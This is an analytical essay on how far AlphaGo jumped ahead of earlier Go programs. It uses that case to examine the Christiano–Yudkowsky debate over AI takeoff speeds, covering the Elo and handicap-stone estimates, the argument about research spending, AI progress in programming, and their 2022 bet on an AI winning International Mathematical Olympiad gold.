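The biggest item was hardware, since the largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program on record. Brundage argued that the state of the art in AI at any one time depends on the budget. Comparing this version with Crazy Stone meant comparing the best program a rich company could run with the best a small team could run.

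With the least hardware DeepMind reported, AlphaGo was rated around 2,200 Elo, only about 270 points above Crazy Stone, or a little more than one amateur dan. Its lead was about 960 points on the single machine from DeepMind's tournament and about 1,200 on many machines. None of these comparisons is quite fair, because Crazy Stone might also have improved on a bigger machine, which Brundage wanted someone to test. He thought AlphaGo was probably somewhat better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

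Brundage made a similar point about staffing. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on its team, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program. David Silver and Aja Huang, two leading members of DeepMind's team, were experts in computer Go, and the team had built some Go knowledge into the search by hand. Brundage wrote that he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari program to Go and got the same result.

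It was also unclear how much AlphaGo depended on human games. DeepMind settled this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. AlphaGo Zero also needed much less hardware during a game, so heavy match hardware couldn't explain its strength. But its training still took a lot of computing power, which few other groups could have afforded.

Brundage also pointed out that rival programs had started to improve quickly before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's program had gained two to three dan in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan on the KGS server. An experimental version of Zen briefly ranked in the 7 dan range there in January 2016. Both programs used neural networks. HAL 90210 (2016) reported in the Guardian column *No Go* that Facebook's researchers had first posted their paper in November 2015 and that their program had come third in a computer Go competition.

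These programs narrow AlphaGo's lead. But if neural networks caused the jump in Go, rivals that used them are part of the jump, not the earlier trend. They are better evidence that DeepMind wasn't alone, since at least two other teams were already making progress with a similar approach. Yudkowsky was sceptical of Brundage's analysis.

One of Brundage's observations partly supports Yudkowsky, though. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 Elo, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a professional. Brundage said this may suggest that human players occupy a fairly small part of the possible range of skill. He speculated that if DeepMind had done the same project 10 or 20 years later, better computers might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in one step. He noticed something similar in Atari games, where AI was close to human performance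 only around 2014 and 2015.

Programs took much longer to cross the whole human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that they took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman. She judged that they had passed beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017, the year of the Ke Jie match, though the evidence for the early years is mostly informed guesses. More hardware can move a program quickly through the top of the range, but people first have to find a method that improves with more hardware, and in Go that took decades.

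Brundage later applied the same standard to his own forecasts. In early 2017 he had extended the trend in Atari scores and predicted, with 80% confidence, that the best program's median score at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500% of a professional game tester's. The program Ape-X reached 434%. In his review of the forecasts, Brundage counted this as a success but noted that Ape-X had used much more computing power than earlier programs. The best program with resources comparable to those of 2016 reached only 223%, which would have made the forecast wrong. Progress in AI can therefore look fast or slow depending on whether the trend holds hardware constant.

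### What forecasters expected

Brundage also doubted that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early. He knew of no careful survey of what experts had expected, and he thought people were relying on a few selected opinions. Only forecasts made before DeepMind announced AlphaGo on 27 January 2016 can show how surprising it was, because later forecasters already knew about the program.

The earlier forecasts varied widely. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it might take about a decade, close to Coulom's guess that year. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asked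 whether an AI would beat a top human player during 2016.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | programs pass the best humans in about 2015 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | a win over the world champion in about 2024 |
| Coulom | 2014 | a win without a handicap in perhaps 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | superhuman Go by 2020 at the latest |
| Metaculus | before 27 January 2016 | about 30% for a win over a top player in 2016 |
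| Metaculus | after 27 January 2016 | about 90% for the same question |
| Metaculus | before the Lee match | 64% that AlphaGo beats Lee |
| Good Judgment Open | 8 March 2016 | 65% that AlphaGo beats Lee |

Yamashita was about one year too early, while Bostrom and Coulom were about eight years too late. The choice of trend explains much of the difference. Cho Chikun's handicap games in March 2015 put the best programs three to four stones behind a strong professional. Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one dan a year, and at that rate they would have closed such a gap by about 2019. At the slower recent rate on the KGS server, one dan in three years, closing it would have taken around ten years. So the claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of trend depends on using the slow years just before it as the baseline. Brundage noted that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later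 date too if he had repeated his calculation after the slowdown.

These forecasts also depended on how much effort people would put in. Alex Champandard, a game AI specialist, said experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that Google or another big company could speed up progress in Go if it made a serious attempt. Someone could have understood the technology well and still been surprised by DeepMind's investment. The 30% on Metaculus is also an imperfect measure of surprise, because Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

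After the announcement, most forecasters expected AlphaGo to win. On Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, the forecast of its chances had been fairly stable at around 65% since early February. Yudkowsky, however, recalled that "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee. When others pointed out the two sites' figures in 2021, he replied that anyone could take part in them and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. He may have been right about that group, but the public forecasts favoured AlphaGo by almost two to one before the first game.

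## AlphaGo in the Christiano-Yudkowsky argument over takeoff

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be very fast by ordinary standards, since it takes growth of about 19% a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Scott Alexander noted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his 2022 review of the debate on Astral Codex Ten.

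Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world a great deal. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Yudkowsky's examples

One argument for a fast takeoff is that general AI depends on an undiscovered "secret sauce", a key insight that makes everything work at once. Christiano thought such insights were historically uncommon, and he asked people who believed the argument for their best examples.

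Yudkowsky answered on 14 September 2021, when he went through the essay in an online chat. His examples included AlphaGo, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said AlphaGo contained very little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. Its parts had precursors, he argued, but these didn't form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He therefore rejected the inference that if a slightly worse AI comes first, it will have nearly as large an effect.

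Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo itself, and Yudkowsky's 2016 writing played only a minor part. During the chat, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger linked to Yudkowsky's short reply to Brundage about AlphaGo as a break in the trend. A reader later copied the January 2016 post into the comments under a published transcript.

### How many years ahead?

On 21 September Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to measure it.

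He first estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. They had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was roughly on schedule. It was also within one or two stones of the best humans, a gap that even more computing power could close.

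Christiano then said this understated the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype and still improving quickly. AlphaGo Zero gained about another 8 stones. (He called it AlphaZero, a later program, but he cited the AlphaGo Zero paper.) This put DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He subtracted about 3 stones for computing power and got roughly 6 years, then settled on 5 because he thought DeepMind's way of rating its programs exaggerated the gap.

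Two hours later he redid the sum in Elo and got a bigger answer. He put past progress at about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero at about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

The 5 is the number of years from 2012 to 2017. He subtracted at least 2 years for match hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which left 7 to 9. In a later edit, he wrote that his best guess was "probably 10 years ahead", which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

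DeepMind's ratings mostly support his figures. The version that beat Fan Hui got almost the same rating in the tournaments for both AlphaGo papers, so the two sets of ratings are close enough to combine. One stone here equals 230 Elo points.

| Gap | Elo points | In stones | Christiano's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan, one machine | 961 | 4.2 | 4–5 stones |
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan, many machines | 1,215 | 5.3 | 4–5 stones |
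| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero | 2,041 | 8.9 | about 8 stones |
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 | 14.2 | about 3,200 points |

His starting date is more doubtful. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone for a paper that came out in January 2016, so the version it tested was probably from about 2015, not 2012. Counting from 2015 leaves only 2 years to subtract, which raises the lead before corrections from 11 years to 14.

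Christiano's claim that the first AlphaGo was on schedule has the same problem. Programs on the KGS server had gained only about one dan in the three years to 2014, so nearly all of the progress that he spread over four years came at the end, when AlphaGo arrived.

If Christiano had used those slow years as his past rate, 3,200 points would have been about 42 years of progress. Nobody in the discussion defended a number like that, but it shows how much any figure in years depends on the past rate chosen.

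Yudkowsky worried that someone who converted Elo into handicap stones afterwards might have searched the past for a measure "that made things look predictable again". He said Elo was the obvious measure, and asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. To him, going from a 5 dan amateur to a 9 dan professional in four years felt like an enormous leap.

Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. This is a good answer for Go, especially since his estimate rose when he switched openly to Elo. But a stone in this sense differs from a handicap stone. KataGo lost its 2026 match while giving Shin Jin-seo only two handicap stones, so a program that is 8 "stones" stronger by rating can't necessarily give a top professional anything close to 8 handicap stones. The two men had also agreed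 a week earlier that Elo becomes unreliable far above human level, where only a few programs play each other.

A jump of ten years' progress would still be unusual. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare in technology, and that the group had verified around five. The group had not investigated AlphaZero, but said that a large jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already been working on, would make it expect more jumps around the arrival of general AI. Go looks like such a measure, although few people had worked on it. Alexander wrote that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines", but didn't quantify the improvement.

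### Spending and jumps

Christiano granted the ten-year figure but still didn't expect a fast takeoff, because he thought he knew why Go programs had improved so suddenly. Very little money had gone into them before AlphaGo. Zen, for example, was mostly the work of a single programmer. When a large lab enters a field like that, it can make several years of progress at once. Christiano called this "pulling an AlphaGo", and he thought it would stop being possible as spending grew, because the firms already competing would have found the easy improvements.

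Christiano expected this to apply strongly to general AI. In 2021 he put AI research spending at about $10 billion a year, and he thought it would be in the trillions by the time AI was transforming the economy. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If an AI could "foom" in a day, someone would have had one years earlier that could do it in a month, and that earlier AI would have taken off first. He allowed that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

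DeepMind's later progress in Go doesn't fit this account perfectly. AlphaGo gained 1,119 Elo points between the Lee match in March 2016 and the Master games in January 2017, more than five years of progress at the old rate. By then a rich company had already been working on the problem for some time. Christiano could reply that a team of 15 to 20 people is tiny compared with an industry, and that catching up can take a few years. That's plausible, but it means the fast period may continue after the first big investor arrives.

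Yudkowsky answered that smooth inputs need not produce smooth results. His example was a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. At 1.001, it grows until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first reactor has about 0.005% of its original number of neutrons, and the second has about 22,000 times its original number. The two designs differ only slightly, and an engineer could graph a smooth progression from one to the other.

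Alexander gave a version of this for AI. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while a rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the important step would happen in a crowded field. He and Christiano argued about this in November 2021, using EfficientZero as an example. EfficientZero was a new program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, DeepMind's earlier program, MuZero, would have needed about four times as much data to do as well. Yudkowsky at first thought this might falsify Christiano's view.

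Christiano wasn't very surprised. He guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so he considered another fourfold gain fast but not shocking. He also didn't think DeepMind had tried hard to learn from so little data. If it had, he would have given a similar-sized project only a 10–20% chance of making such a big advance.

Yudkowsky replied that the last step to general AI could be just as neglected. He said people might leave a promising line of research alone for two years before someone picked it up. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and said that a big application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

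This seems to be the crux. Bensinger pointed out in another exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano that whether there is an algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that needs little compute is "just a fact about the physical world". Heavy spending makes it more likely that someone finds such an algorithm early, while it's still weak, but can't guarantee that the weak version is useful. Christiano's argument depends on both the spending and useful weak versions, and AlphaGo is evidence mainly about the spending.

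### Programming after Codex

Yudkowsky suggested in January 2016 that programming might see the next sudden jump, which makes it a useful test. In their September 2021 chat, he and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best coding assistant hadn't been useful. Christiano said that Codex wasn't useful yet either. He expected assistants to go from bad to slightly less bad, and to speed up programming a lot well before AI became dangerous. He guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

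Yudkowsky didn't offer a competing growth forecast. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years and lots of programmers adopted it. So although steady growth would support Christiano, who predicted it, hardly any outcome would count against Yudkowsky.

The measured ability of AI agents has grown fairly steadily. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. At that rate it more than triples every year, so programmers could easily experience the progress as a series of shocks. But no single model has exceeded the trend by as much as AlphaGo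 did in Go.

Competition results also show that more than one company is near the front of the field. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental model solved the last and hardest, according to Willison (2025). Google's system solved 10, enough for a gold medal.

Revenue grew much faster than Christiano guessed. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 would have brought it to $160 million in 2025. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its general release. Christiano had said that such a big jump in value for one product would surprise him. But the market was already crowded and heavily funded, so this isn't an example of a neglected idea overtaking everyone else.

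### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on because their near-term predictions were often similar. The exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In November 2021 they gave different odds that an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in February 2022. The AI had to exist before the Olympiad it attempted and work within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability of a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

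Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits. Both thought gold was unlikely, so a win for Yudkowsky would mean his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's.

Christiano also said beforehand that if he lost the bet, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he didn't think the bet tested his argument about spending, since theorem proving had attracted little investment and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

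In a 2025 comment on the betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, posted before that year's contest, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. He had thought that a more traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year with convenient problems, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems.

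In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level, scoring 35 points out of 42 by solving the first five problems. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the Olympiad's own graders had certified its score. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI hadn't officially entered. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. Yudkowsky won the bet. A commenter under Christiano's 2022 post reported that the betting market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was consistent with Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

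The 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) surprised forecasters more than it broke a trend. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a record of the median forecast for the first AI gold medal, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Google's system had already scored 28 points in 2024, enough for a silver medal, though it took longer than the contest allows. Mowshowitz also quotes a mathematician who thought that AI solving problems that take people about an hour and a half was "right on time" by METR's graph. METR had published that trend before the Olympiad, so Yudkowsky's worry about measures chosen in hindsight applies less here, although a trend in software tasks applies only loosely to mathematics.

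The year's problems also made gold less informative than it sounds. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that all five solved problems were much easier than the hardest one Google's system had solved in 2024, and that the sixth was much harder. The method was more unexpected, because OpenAI used a general language model without tools, whereas Google's 2024 system was specialized. Still, two companies got the same score in the same week with somewhat different approaches, while in Go no other company had matched DeepMind.
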